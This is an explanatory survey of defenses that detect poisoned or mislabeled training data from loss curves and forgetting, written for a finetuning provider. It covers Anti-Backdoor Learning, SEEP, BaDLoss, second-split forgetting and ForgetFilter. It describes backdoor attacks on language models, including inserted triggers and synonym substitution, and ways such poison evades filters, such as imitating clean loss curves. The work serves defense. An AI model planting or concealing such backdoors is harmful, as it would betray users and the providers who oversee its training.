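In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) introduced the idea of using early learning as a defense. They poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 photos with each of nine attacks in turn, trained a network on each version, and plotted average loss on clean and poisoned photos. In all nine cases, the loss on poisoned photos fell faster than the loss on clean photos during the first few epochs. For six of the attacks, it was almost zero after two epochs. The three slower attacks were SIG, which lays a faint wave pattern over the whole photo, and FC and LBA, which are built around the network's internal features.

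Li and colleagues conclude that the network learns stronger attacks faster. With the simplest attack, a small grid pattern called BadNets, the loss on poisoned photos fell faster at a 10% poisoning rate than at 5% or 1%. The link is weaker across different attacks. SIG and LBA both succeeded on more than 99% of triggered test photos, yet they were among the three attacks that the network learned slowly.

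Their defense has two stages, isolating some of the poison and then unlearning the backdoor. In their experiments it ran for 100 epochs:

1. For the first 20 epochs, the network trains with a modified loss that stops most examples from getting too easy.
2. The defender then sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss as suspected poison.
3. For 60 epochs, the network trains normally on the full dataset, which restores its accuracy.
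4. For the last 20 epochs, training raises the loss on the suspected poison, so that the network unlearns the link between trigger and label.

The modified loss in the first step is

$$\text{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss on an example and $\gamma$ is 0.5. Above 0.5 the example trains as usual. Below 0.5 the sign flips, and training pushes the loss back up. Clean examples therefore hover around 0.5, while the loss on backdoor examples falls so fast that it breaks through.

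Over ten attacks on CIFAR-10 (the nine plus one more), the procedure cut the average success rate from 97.73% to 7.69%, though the most resistant attack still succeeded 29.81% of the time. Accuracy on clean test photos rose slightly, from 83.55% to 84.76%. When the training data was unpoisoned, the procedure lowered accuracy slightly, from 89.12% to 88.41%.

### Why not just delete the low-loss examples?

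Li and colleagues give several reasons why this simpler rule fails. The plotted losses are averages, and some backdoor examples still have a high loss, so the rule would miss them. Two of the attacks tested can succeed even if only 50 or 100 poisoned photos remain. After about 20 epochs, many clean examples also have a low loss. By the time the poisoned examples stand out, the network has already learned the backdoor, so the defender has to remove it from the network as well as from the data.

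They also measured how much the modified loss helps. With BadNets poisoning 10% of the training data, they set aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss after 20 epochs of ordinary training. Of these, 26% were poisoned on CIFAR-10, 21% on a set of larger photos, and 89% on a set of traffic signs. With the modified loss, all the examples set aside were poisoned on all three datasets. Random selection would give 10%, so ranking by ordinary loss at epoch 20 beat chance, but only modestly on two of the three datasets.

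Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of the photos, so deleting the 1% with the lowest loss left at least nine tenths of the poisoned photos in the data. When they retrained from scratch after this deletion, the attack still succeeded every time. Deleting the 20% with the lowest loss instead reduced the success rate to 11.21%, but at least half of the deleted photos were clean.

For a finetuning provider, the small pure sample may be the most useful part of the method. If a reviewer reads a few dozen suspicious examples and finds the same odd phrase in all of them, the provider can reject the whole file without finding every poisoned example. But getting that sample requires a separate training run with the modified loss. The value of 0.5 also comes from image classification, and many harmless written answers have an average loss below 0.5 even before finetuning.

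### SEEP: the same idea on text

*SEEP* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested the signal under conditions much closer to commercial finetuning. It finetuned BERT for three epochs on four text classification tasks, with 20% of the training examples poisoned in most experiments. Two of its four attacks insert fixed text, either rare words or a whole sentence. A third rewrites each text into an unusual sentence structure. The fourth, word substitution, replaces words with synonyms that a model was trained to choose, so there is no single phrase for a reader to spot.

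SEEP starts from the confidence curves of *Dataset Cartography*. On those maps, most of the poison lies in the region of high mean confidence, where the easy examples are. Ordinary mean confidence can't separate the two well, because probabilities near 1 all look alike. SEEP therefore averages a different quantity over the $E$ epochs:

$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} \frac{1}{1 - p_e(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

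For example, suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.99 and 0.999 to a poisoned example's label after the three epochs, and 0.6, 0.95 and 0.98 to a clean example's label. The ordinary means are similar, at 0.86 and 0.84, but the inverse confidence is about 368 for the poisoned example and 24 for the clean one. The formula greatly magnifies small differences between probabilities near 1, so a single epoch of extreme confidence can largely determine the score.

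SEEP takes the 1% of examples with the highest scores as seeds, which are the first suspects. It then adds each seed's five nearest neighbors in the model's last hidden layer. It repeats this from the enlarged set and stops when the newly added examples lie too far from where the seeds are concentrated. The defender discards all the suspects and retrains.

The table gives averages over the four attacks. Its last column is the attack success rate on a model trained only on clean data. Such a model sometimes gives a triggered test input the attacker's label by mistake, so no filter can be expected to push the rate much lower.

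| Task | Recall | False positive rate | Attack success, no defense | With SEEP | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 97.6% | 3.0% | 98.4% | 12.3% | 10.5% |
| Offensive posts (OLID) | 98.3% | 5.9% | 98.5% | 50.4% | 43.2% |
| News topics (AG News) | 99.7% | 13.4% | 99.7% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Question answering (QNLI) | 99.5% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 9.3% | 6.6% |

These are good results for a filter that needs no known-clean data, but the false positive rates vary widely. On the news task, SEEP would discard about 11,600 of the 86,400 clean examples. Test accuracy barely fell, because the dataset is far larger than the task requires. For a customer with only 500 examples, losing a similar share might reduce accuracy noticeably.

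He and colleagues also ran *Anti-Backdoor Learning*'s method on the same tasks, with inconsistent results. On news topics, it eliminated the sentence-structure and word-substitution attacks but had almost no effect on the two insertion attacks. On offensive posts, it stopped none of the attacks. The outcome probably depends on the seed examples, because if most of them are clean, the unlearning stage works on the wrong examples.

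### Curves alone miss the harder attack

SEEP combines per-example curves with distances between hidden representations, so its overall results don't measure how well the curves work alone. He et al. tested this by ranking examples by their curves and discarding as many as the full method did. The table gives attack success rates after retraining.

| Task | Attack | No defense | Curves alone | Full SEEP |
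|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Inserted sentence | 100.0% | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| Film reviews | Word substitution | 97.7% | 95.6% | 29.4% |
| Question answering | Inserted sentence | 100.0% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| Question answering | Word substitution | 99.2% | 48.8% | 15.6% |

The curves account for nearly all of the full method's effect against the inserted sentence. They are almost no help against word substitution on film reviews, where the full method still comes within seven points of the 22.4% that a clean model shows on the same test. He et al. suggest that the model needs more training steps to connect the substituted words with the label. In the ticket calculation, $t$ is small because the trigger varies from example to example.

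Yet the same curves supplied the seeds for the full method. At 20% poison, the top 1% of examples ranked by the curves can contain at most a twentieth of the poisoned examples, and it contained enough of them to start the search. The curves did not rank the remaining poisoned examples above the clean data. A provider may therefore be able to rely on the most extreme curve-based scores but learn little from those slightly below them.

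The seeds also depend on the exact formula. When He and colleagues replaced inverse confidence with the ordinary mean, enough clean examples got into the seed set to distort the neighbor search. Against word substitution, the false positive rate rose from 5.73% to 46.26% on film reviews and from 0.50% to 87.93% on question answering.

With only 1% of the data poisoned and no defense, the word substitution attack still succeeded 83.9% of the time on film reviews and 95.1% on question answering. SEEP cut these rates to 26.3% and 29.6%. *Anti-Backdoor Learning*'s method left them at 82.0% and 93.9%, although it had cut the question answering rate to 0.2% when 5% of the data was poisoned. These results are encouraging for SEEP, but they don't show how much clean data the filter discarded. At 1% poison, there are as many seeds as poisoned examples, so the seed set contains no clean data only if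 every poisoned example ranks ahead of every clean one.

SEEP also protected larger models. Against word substitution, Llama 2 7B ended with an attack success rate of 18.3% on film reviews and 7.7% on question answering, and Mistral 7B with 16.8% and 8.5%. Without the defense, all four rates were above 97%. This shows that removing the suspected examples works for models of that size, but it's weaker evidence about how fast they learn poisoned examples. The tasks were also still classification with a handful of labels, so there was no long answer over which averaging could hide the harmful part.

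### Starting from a few seeds and refining

Like SEEP, several image defenses use the loss to make a first guess at which examples are poisoned, then improve that guess by other means. *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (Chen, Wu and Zhou, 2023) starts with the modified loss from *Anti-Backdoor Learning* and treats the lowest-loss 1% of photos as probable poison and the highest-loss 20% as probably clean. It then finds the network's internal channels that respond much more strongly to the first group than to the second, scores every photo on those channels, and splits the dataset in two. The method adds the photos on the clean side to the clean group, which gives a better picture of normal activity, and repeats the process.

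On CIFAR-10, with 5% of the photos poisoned in most tests, this method found 99.95% of the poisoned photos with a false positive rate of 0.06%, averaged over seven attacks. *Anti-Backdoor Learning*'s isolation step, run on the same data, found 90.64% with a false positive rate of 1.07%. The method needed more than one round: in a test with 20% of the photos poisoned, the first round flagged around 30% of the clean photos, and BadNets still succeeded 99.81% of the time against a model trained after that round. After two rounds, its success rate was 0.54%.

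The method worked even when the first guess was inaccurate. Chen and colleagues filled up to 80% of the probable-poison group with clean photos, and the method still found at least 99.7% of the poison in every attack they tried. The low precision of a plain loss ranking is therefore less of a problem, as long as the group contains some poison and the model's internal activity separates it from the rest.

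*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) uses only losses for its refinement. After training on everything, it keeps the half of the data with the lowest loss and raises the loss on the other half, which is mostly clean. This widens the gap between clean and poisoned losses, so the next low-loss group contains a larger share of poison. It repeats the split because some clean examples end ordinary training with losses as low as the poison's.

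### Backdoors that the model learns late

Later work has found exceptions to early learning. Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, report that networks fit poisoned images first when the backdoor is strong and clean images first when it is weak. A backdoor is weaker when the trigger is small, when a small share of the images is poisoned, or when the attacker adds images that contain the trigger but have the correct label, which counteract the poisoned ones. Their defense has a component for each case and needs ten known-clean images per class. It kept attack success below 10% on all three of their benchmark attacks, while every earlier defense they compared it with allowed more than 60% on at least one.

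Using a pretrained model can also remove the speed difference. In *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a network trained from scratch learned poisoned images faster than clean ones. The researchers then trained only a small classifier on top of a clean, frozen, pretrained image encoder. This classifier learned BadNets images at about the same pace as clean ones, and images with a blended-in trigger more slowly. For both attacks, the lowest-loss 1% and 5% of a traffic-sign dataset contained no poisoned images, so a provider that deleted the 1,960 images in the 5% group would have discarded only good data.

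Language model finetuning falls between these two cases. LoRA changes the model's inner layers, so it can alter the model more than training a new classifier on a frozen encoder can, but it starts from a model that already handles most clean text well. SEEP's success with inserted sentences shows that backdoor examples can still be learned early in a pretrained model when all of BERT's weights are trained. Given the traffic-sign result, a provider can't assume that this will happen with every training method.

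The share of poison also matters, and many of these tests used between 5% and 20%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) finetuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service with varying amounts of clean and poisoned data. Attack success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and adding clean data had little effect. The same poison can therefore work in a much larger file, where its share is smaller and, by the ticket calculation, its loss would start to fall later. Tests at 10% or 20% poison may overstate how well the signal works in the files where a provider most needs it.

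### Flagging both fast and slow examples

A rule that flags examples the model learns slowly, such as one built to find wrong labels, misses any poison that the model learns early. If the provider reverses the rule to flag examples learned early, it flags much ordinary data, because the first examples a model learns are often the most typical ones, like the 900 common examples in the earlier calculation.

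Finetuning files are full of such material, and customers often include it deliberately. A customer may want every answer to open with the same greeting, or every ticket that mentions a certain product code to get the same stock reply. The second request has the structure of a backdoor, a fixed cue paired with a fixed response, so its training curves can look the same. A language model may also predict some harmless answers almost perfectly before finetuning. The provider can account for this by measuring how far the loss has fallen since the start, but the loss falls quickly on repeated stock replies as well as on backdoor examples.

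Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, tested a two-sided rule on images. Their method, BaDLoss, adds 250 known-clean examples to the training data and records every example's loss over 30 epochs. If $s_i$ is the list of losses for example $i$, its score is the logarithm of its average distance to the 50 most similar clean curves:

$$a_i = \log\Big(\frac{1}{50}\sum_{g \in N_i} \lVert s_i - g \rVert\Big)$$

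Here $N_i$ is the set of those 50 curves. An example scores high if the model learns it unusually fast or unusually slowly, so the defender doesn't have to know which to expect. This matters because the model learned some of the paper's seven CIFAR-10 attacks faster than clean data and others more slowly. It learned one of them, which blends random noise into the photo, more slowly when the share of poison was low and faster when the share was high enough.

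With all the attacks used at once, BaDLoss cut the average attack success rate to 7.98% on CIFAR-10 and 10.29% on traffic signs, while the other defenses averaged 64.48% and 84.28%. But BaDLoss discards a fixed 40% of the data, and only about 8% of the CIFAR-10 photos were poisoned, so its precision was at most 20% and it removed at least 35% of the clean photos. When Alex and colleagues tested one attack at a time, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.89% to 85.05%, and attacks on traffic signs still succeeded 32.70% of the time on average. They warn that the method may flag more data from small classes, and that an attacker who knows about it could try to imitate the loss curves of clean examples.

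A finetuning provider could copy the design by mixing its own trusted examples into each job, but those examples would have to resemble the customer's data. If the trusted set contained only English support tickets, a customer's Welsh tickets could look abnormal throughout training.

Some newer filters for language models don't use learning speed. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) computes one gradient per example and measures how evenly it spreads over different directions, on the theory that the model has to learn both the ordinary task and the trigger from a poisoned example. In tests on Llama 2 7B with 10% of the examples poisoned, using attacks that add a malicious link to the answer, the filter found every poisoned example. On one of the question-answering datasets its F1 was between about 70% and 73%, which at full recall means that more than 40% of the examples it flagged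 were clean.

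## Forgetting during a second round of training

A mislabeled ticket and a rare but correct one can have almost the same training curve. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) reports that when classifiers stop training on both kinds of example and continue on other data, they forget the mislabeled ones quickly and the rare ones slowly. If models also forgot the harmful examples in a finetuning file quickly, a provider could remove them and keep the customer's unusual but legitimate data.

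### The procedure

Maini and colleagues split each training set at random into two equal halves, A and B. They then took these steps:

1. Train a network on A until it classifies every example in A correctly.
2. Continue training the same network on B alone, with the same settings.
3. After every epoch of both rounds, record the network's prediction for each example in A.

An example's learning time is the epoch of the first round from which the network always classifies it correctly. Its forgetting time is the epoch of the second round from which the network never classifies it correctly again. If $\hat y_i^{A,t}$ and $\hat y_i^{B,t}$ are the predictions for example $i$ after $t$ epochs on A and on B, then

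$$\text{learn}_i = \min\{s : \hat y_i^{A,t} = y_i \text{ for all } t \ge s\}, \qquad \text{forget}_i = \min\{s : \hat y_i^{B,t} \neq y_i \text{ for all } t \ge s\}$$

Suppose the network classifies a photo correctly after epochs 1 and 3 of the second round, but misclassifies it after epoch 2 and every epoch from 4 on. The photo's forgetting time is 4. Many correctly labeled examples have no forgetting time, because the network still classifies them correctly when the second round ends.

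Forgetting during a second round of training differs from the forgetting events that Toneva and colleagues counted, which happen while the network is still training on the example. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) similarly distinguishes forgetting within one training run from forgetting caused by later training on something else.

The support tickets suggest why a second round could help. The model no longer trains on the mislabeled billing complaint, but B contains many ordinary billing complaints, and training on them raises the loss on the mislabeled one. It hardly changes the loss on a Welsh ticket, which has little in common with those complaints.

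### Detecting wrong labels in photos

Maini and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in both halves of five image datasets and measured how well each statistic separated the mislabeled images from the rest. The table gives the AUC. Cumulative accuracy is the number of epochs at which the network classifies an example correctly, and cumulative confidence adds up the probability it assigns to the recorded label. The last row combines the rankings by learning time and forgetting time.

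| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette | MNIST | EMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning time | 0.740 | 0.700 | 0.834 | 0.973 | 0.987 |
| Cumulative accuracy, first round | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.912 | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| Cumulative confidence, first round | 0.947 | 0.860 | 0.786 | 0.965 | 0.984 |
| Forgetting events, first round | 0.580 | 0.300 | 0.781 | 0.377 | 0.386 |
| Forgetting time | 0.938 | 0.865 | 0.931 | 0.997 | 0.987 |
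| Cumulative accuracy, second round | 0.941 | 0.885 | 0.941 | 0.998 | 0.989 |
| Learning and forgetting time combined | 0.958 | 0.926 | 0.957 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

Forgetting time does much better than learning time on the three harder datasets. In Maini and colleagues' own figures, however, cumulative confidence from the first round scores slightly higher than forgetting time on CIFAR-10, and cumulative accuracy from the first round beats both second-round measures on CIFAR-100. These results contradict their statement that forgetting time outperforms the alternatives on all the datasets.

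The combined ranking has or ties for the highest score on every dataset, so the second round adds information. But the gain in AUC over the best first-round measure is at most 0.045, and on CIFAR-10 it is 0.011. A provider that only wanted to find wrong labels could reasonably decide that the gain isn't worth a second round of training.

The count of forgetting events scores below 0.5 on three datasets, so the network forgot mislabeled images less often than clean ones. Maini and colleagues suggest that the network learned the mislabeled images so late that it had little time left to forget them. Toneva and colleagues had found that mislabeled images in CIFAR-10 were forgotten more often than clean ones, so the count seems to depend heavily on the length and settings of the training run.

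### Rare and difficult examples

An AUC compares mislabeled examples with all the others, most of which are easy. It is more important to compare them with examples that are hard but correctly labeled, which Maini and colleagues did most directly on artificial data. They generated points from common groups, from rare groups with few members, and from "complex" groups with a weaker signal, then mislabeled some points from the common groups. During the second round, the network forgot the mislabeled points quickly, the rare ones slowly, and the complex ones not at all.

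For a test on real photos, they used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 families of five, such as five kinds of tree. The network had to name only the family. Within each family, they kept 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 photos of the five classes, and they averaged the results over 20 runs that varied which classes were rare. How common a class was strongly affected learning time but hardly affected forgetting time.

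That is encouraging, but this dataset contained no deliberately mislabeled photos, so the experiment doesn't measure how well forgetting time separates the two kinds. The random split also put about 16 photos of even the rarest classes into B, so the network kept training on the same classes during the second round, which would have helped it remember the photos in A. If a customer's data had only one Welsh ticket, the second round would contain no other Welsh tickets to help the model remember it.

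Maini and colleagues first tried a more natural kind of rarity, photos of buses and people taken from unusual angles. They found no strong link between how common an angle was and how fast the network learned the photo. They suspect that some rare views are easy to learn, and they built the CIFAR-100 test to remove such differences in difficulty, which real customer data will have.

Another experiment did combine hard and mislabeled images, by mixing handwritten digits, which are easy, with CIFAR-10 photos, which are harder, and changing 10% of the labels in each. The network learned many correctly labeled photos as slowly as the mislabeled images, but forgetting time still separated the two groups well. There is therefore better evidence that forgetting time distinguishes mislabeled examples from difficult ones than that it distinguishes them from rare ones.

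### What happens when the suspects are removed

Maini and colleagues also removed increasing numbers of photos from CIFAR-10 and retrained. When some labels were wrong, removing the photos that the network forgot soonest improved its accuracy on test photos. Removing the photos it learned last did little better than removing photos at random, and after larger cuts it did clearly worse, evidently because some late-learned photos were rare but useful. With the original labels, removing the soonest-forgotten photos reduced accuracy less than random removal did.

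In another test, A contained 50,000 images that a generator had produced and another model had labeled, while B contained real CIFAR-10 photos. Removing the generated images that the network forgot soonest improved accuracy on real photos by up to 10% for an older generator and by less than 2% for a newer one. B doesn't have to come from the same source as A, so a provider could use data it trusts for B.

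In the paper's one experiment on a language model, Maini and colleagues finetuned BERT on one half of the film reviews in SST-2 and then on the other. They list ten sentences that BERT forgot by the third epoch of the second round, and all ten are mislabeled. One is "Lacks depth", labeled positive. The result is more convincing than one with artificial noise because these were real errors in a public dataset. But the paper doesn't report how many other mislabeled reviews BERT remembered or how many correctly labeled ones it forgot a little later, so a provider can't calculate recall or a false positive rate from it.

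### Why mislabeled examples go first

Maini and colleagues prove a version of their result for a linear model with two classes, labeled $+1$ and $-1$. Each example belongs to a group, and its input $x_i$ is the group's average plus random noise. The group averages are at right angles to one another, so examples from different groups overlap only through the noise. A and B both contain many examples from two common groups. A also contains one mislabeled example from a common group and one rare example, the only member of its group. B contains no mislabeled or rare examples.

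The model classifies an example as recorded when the margin $y_i\, w \cdot x_i$ is positive, where $w$ is the model's list of weights. After $T$ epochs on A, the mislabeled and rare examples both have margins of about $\log T$. Training on B then adds a weighted sum of B's examples to $w$, which changes the margin of an example in A by

$$\sum_{j \in B} \beta_j\, (y_i x_i) \cdot (y_j x_j)$$

The weights $\beta_j$ are never negative. For a linear model, the inner product in this sum has the same sign as the gradient alignment of the two examples. The mislabeled example has many relatives in B with the opposite label, so those inner products are negative and add up. The rare example has no relatives in B, so its inner products are only noise and mostly cancel out. The two margins become

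$$\text{mislabeled: } \log T + \text{noise} - k\mu^2 B_1, \qquad \text{rare: } \log T + \text{noise}$$

Here $k$ is the number of input coordinates that carry a group's signal, $\mu$ is the signal's strength in each, and $B_1$ is the total weight on the mislabeled example's relatives. Suppose $\log T$ is 5 and the noise is at most 2 in either direction. When $k\mu^2 B_1$ reaches 10, the mislabeled example's margin is between −7 and −3 and the rare example's is between 3 and 7, so the model has forgotten the mislabeled example but not the rare one.

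The theorem states that such a moment exists with high probability. If a fixed share of the coordinates carries signal, the probability of failure shrinks exponentially as the number of coordinates grows.

The moment passes as training on B continues. With unlimited training, what the model learned from A becomes negligible, and the model approaches the classifier it would have become from training on B alone. That classifier gives the mislabeled example its true label. Its training data contained nothing like the rare example, so it classifies that example more or less at random, and about half of all rare examples would count as forgotten after a very long second round. A provider therefore has to record when the model forgets each example, because a single check at the end could be misleading.

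### Correct examples that the model forgets quickly

The assumption that B contains no wrong labels matters less than it might seem, because the photo experiments had 10% wrong labels in B too. Those labels were spread over nine other classes, so only about 1% of the horses in B had any particular wrong label, far too few to outweigh the correctly labeled horses.

The assumption that rare examples have nothing in common with the rest of the data is harder to drop. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from airplanes, it soon forgot correctly labeled photos of horses against blue backgrounds and airplanes against green ones. The network had apparently relied on the background, so training on B's many airplanes in the sky made it more likely to classify a horse against the sky as an airplane.

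The method can also miss wrong labels. When Maini and colleagues placed the mislabeled points of their artificial dataset in rare groups, the network forgot them about as slowly as it forgot the rare correct ones. For the support tickets, these results suggest four outcomes:

| Ticket in A | Similar tickets in B | Expected forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary billing complaint with the wrong label | Many, with the correct label | Fast |
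| Correctly labeled ticket in Welsh | Almost none | Slow |
| Double charge caused by a software bug, correctly labeled "technical fault" | Many that look similar, labeled "billing" | Fast |
| Ticket in Welsh with the wrong label | Almost none | Slow |

Forgetting time therefore depends on whether B contradicts an example, and only indirectly on whether the example is wrong. We can use it to distinguish wrong examples from rare ones that resemble nothing else in the file, but not from correct exceptions to a common pattern. Those exceptions may be what the customer most wants the model to learn.

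### Learning rate and repeatability

The learning rate of the second round has to be high enough to make the network forget. At a very low rate, Maini and colleagues' networks could fit B with tiny changes to their weights, so they forgot almost nothing and forgetting time no longer separated the examples. At a very high rate, a network may forget everything. Maini and colleagues found that the first round's rate usually works, though they cut it to a tenth for CIFAR-100. The need for a high enough rate could be a problem for a provider, since finetuning normally uses low rates to preserve what the model already knows.

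Forgetting time is otherwise fairly stable. Its correlation between runs with different random seeds was 0.81, compared with 0.52 for learning time. Forgetting time also separated mislabeled photos from clean ones when the network was trained with the Adam optimizer. Learning time was of little use there because the network learned many mislabeled and clean photos at the same time.

These figures come from networks that Maini and colleagues trained from scratch. Daga and Ramu studied pretrained image classifiers during finetuning, but they measured forgetting within each run, not during a second round of training. They fitted a forgetting rate to each image and found that the rank correlation of these rates between runs was only 0.37 to 0.59. Rates from two different network designs agreed even less on the same data. If second-round forgetting is similarly unstable in finetuned models, a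 provider would have to average scores over several runs before acting on the score of a single example.

### Later tests

In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2024) reran the method with Maini and colleagues' code and compared it with others, including confident learning and curvature. Confident learning compares recorded labels with the model's predicted probabilities. Curvature, Garg and colleagues' own measure, is how sharply the loss bends when the input changes slightly. The table gives AUCs with 1% and 10% of labels changed.

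| Method | CIFAR-10, 1% | CIFAR-10, 10% | CIFAR-100, 1% | CIFAR-100, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning time | 0.873 | 0.830 | 0.852 | 0.785 |
| Confident learning | 0.924 | 0.934 | 0.831 | 0.846 |
| Curvature | 0.974 | 0.929 | 0.909 | 0.843 |
| Forgetting time | 0.945 | 0.900 | 0.948 | 0.910 |
| Curvature and forgetting time | 0.975 | 0.948 | 0.960 | 0.919 |

In the rerun, forgetting time again found wrong labels better than learning time did. Scores were higher when wrong labels were scarce, as bad examples probably are in customer files. On CIFAR-100, forgetting time was the best single method. On CIFAR-10, curvature beat it at every noise level, and confident learning beat it when at least 4% of the labels were wrong. Garg and colleagues didn't test cumulative accuracy, which had earlier beaten forgetting time on CIFAR-100, or whether forgetting time avoids flagging rare examples.

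Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, tried to use the idea to find web images whose captions don't match them, but it worked less well. Training on web data rarely runs long enough to fit every example, and these models have no fixed list of labels, so no prediction flipped. The researchers instead finetuned a pretrained model on a second set of captioned images for five epochs, averaged its similarity score for each original pair over those epochs, and dropped the lowest-scoring pairs.

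Of the 500 pairs they had sorted by hand, 18 were mismatched. The filter removed about 41% of the mismatched pairs and 11% of the others, so roughly seven of every eight pairs it removed were properly matched. Dropping a tenth of the data this way still improved the final model in most tests. The score also measures forgetting imperfectly, because a pair that the pretrained model already matched poorly gets a low average even if the second round changes nothing.

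Maini, Goyal and colleagues warn that the choice of second dataset directly affects what the model forgets. Examples similar to that dataset rank higher, whatever their quality. They used a general collection of captioned images as the second dataset because one close to their main test would have unfairly raised the test score. The same effect could count against a provider's customers if their data differs from the provider's second dataset.

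### Using a second round in a finetuning service

The extra compute is manageable for small jobs. To score a whole file by random halves, the provider has to run the procedure twice, swapping A and B the second time. With the usual number of epochs per round, that adds up to about two extra finetuning jobs, plus the forward-only passes over A. However, *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024), a benchmark of methods for finding hard examples, left out forgetting time because it requires finetuning on a validation dataset. The three epochs of a typical job may also be too few, since a model can't forget an example it hasn't yet learned.

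Written answers need a different definition of forgetting. *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024) measures it as the rise in an example's log perplexity after finetuning on a new task, or as a drop in exact matches with the recorded answer. Log perplexity is the average loss per token, so a few harmful tokens can again have little effect on the result for a long answer.

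Forgetting in language models is also less permanent than the definition of forgetting time implies. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), models forgot some memorized email addresses, but some of these came back after further training on text that shared short token sequences with them. Accidental overlap between B and an uploaded example could likewise bring that example back after the model has forgotten it.

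A model can also retain information internally after its outputs stop showing it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained small models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then finetuned them on sequences that lacked some of its rules. The models quickly stopped using those rules, but their internal representations of the rules deteriorated only after much longer finetuning. A provider should therefore use the second round only to score examples, then finetune a fresh copy of the original model without the rejected examples.

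The biggest difficulty is that the customer's file may contain nothing that contradicts a harmful example, such as the poison instructions among the database queries. Under the theorem, such an example would count as rare, and the model forgets rare examples slowly. If the file contains 50 backdoor examples with the same trigger, a random split puts about 25 of them in B, so training on B continues to reinforce the behavior that the provider hopes the model will forget.

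A provider can avoid this by choosing B itself. B would need to contain examples that contradict the harmful ones, such as refusals of dangerous requests. ForgetFilter, a filter for language models, uses this approach. The approach should work best for overtly harmful examples, because a provider can guess which requests they answer. For a backdoor, the provider would need examples that contain the trigger and a normal answer, but it usually doesn't know the trigger.

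## How aligned language models learn and forget unsafe text

ForgetFilter is the most direct test so far of whether a second round of training can pick out harmful examples in a finetuning file. In *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2024) finetuned aligned models on a mix of unsafe text and other examples, then continued training on safe text. The models readily learned the unsafe text in the first round, but in the second round they forgot more of it than of the other examples. The experiments were run in 2023 on models of that generation, and nobody appears to have repeated them on newer ones.

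### How ForgetFilter works

The method has five steps:

1. Finetune a copy of the aligned model on the customer's whole file.
2. Have this copy answer every prompt in the file, and compare its answers with the recorded ones.
3. Continue training the copy on safe examples that the provider has chosen.
4. Have it answer every prompt again, and measure how far its answers have moved away from the recorded ones.
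5. Remove the examples that it forgot most, and finetune the original aligned model on the rest.

In the photo experiments, a network had forgotten an example once it predicted a different label. Written answers have no labels, so ForgetFilter uses ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words two texts share. If the recorded answer has $a$ words, the model's answer has $b$ words, and they have $m$ words in common, the usual form of the measure is

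$$\text{ROUGE-1} = \frac{2m}{a+b}$$

The forgetting score is the drop in ROUGE-1 between steps 2 and 4, and ForgetFilter removes an example if the drop exceeds 0.1.

That is a low threshold. Suppose the copy reproduces a 20-word answer exactly after the first round, so ROUGE-1 is 1. If two of the 20 words differ after the second round, ROUGE-1 is 0.9 and the example is at the threshold. A third changed word puts it over. If the model refuses instead, it shares hardly any words with the recorded answer, so ROUGE-1 is close to 0 and the score is close to 1.

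Counting shared words works well when the model switches from complying to refusing, but less well for smaller changes. If a dangerous 200-word recipe loses only its one critical quantity, ROUGE-1 drops by 0.005, and the filter treats the example as remembered. A harmless answer can also get a high forgetting score when only its wording changes. "Your refund will arrive within five days" and "You should get your money back by Friday" share one word, so a model that moved from the first to the second would have a forgetting score of about 0.87. The provider also has to generate two answers for every example, which takes longer than computing a loss with forward-only passes.

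### How well it detects unsafe examples

Zhao and colleagues tested three kinds of unsafe data: biased, toxic and harmful. They used 5,000 mixed examples in the first round, varying the unsafe share, and 7,000 safe examples in the second. The table gives F1 scores in percent. The last row, added for comparison, is the calculated score of a filter that flags every example.

| Unsafe data | 25% unsafe | 50% unsafe | 75% unsafe |
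|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 82.3 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| Toxic | 81.2 | 84.7 | 86.3 |
| Harmful | 68.7 | 72.2 | 73.4 |
| Flagging everything | 40.0 | 66.7 | 85.7 |

When 75% of the data is unsafe, flagging every example would beat ForgetFilter on harmful text and nearly match it on toxic text. The results at 25% are more informative for this reason, although few real customer files are likely to contain even that much harmful data.

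F1 can rise with the unsafe share even if the detector gets no better, so recall and the false positive rate are more useful. We can estimate them by assuming that each stayed the same at all three shares. The harmful row then fits a recall of about 59% and a false positive rate of about 4%, and the toxic row fits about 77% and 4%. The biased row fits less closely, at about 88% and 8%. If these estimates are right, ForgetFilter leaves about four in ten harmful examples in the file. That could matter, since Yang and colleagues did serious damage with harmful examples that made up only 0.5% of a file.

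ForgetFilter still made the finished models much safer. Zhao and colleagues report toxicity scores 75% lower than with no safety measure, and 62% lower than with self-correction, which instructs the model to avoid toxic answers. ForgetFilter also did better than replay, which mixes safe examples into the customer's data. Unlike finishing with a round of safe training, it did not reduce performance on the customer's task. The safe round evidently made the models forget some of the task along with the unsafe text.

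The smallest model tested showed no gap in forgetting between unsafe and other examples. If the gap grows with model size, today's much larger models should show it clearly, but the experiments can't confirm that.

### When the safe examples cover the wrong subject

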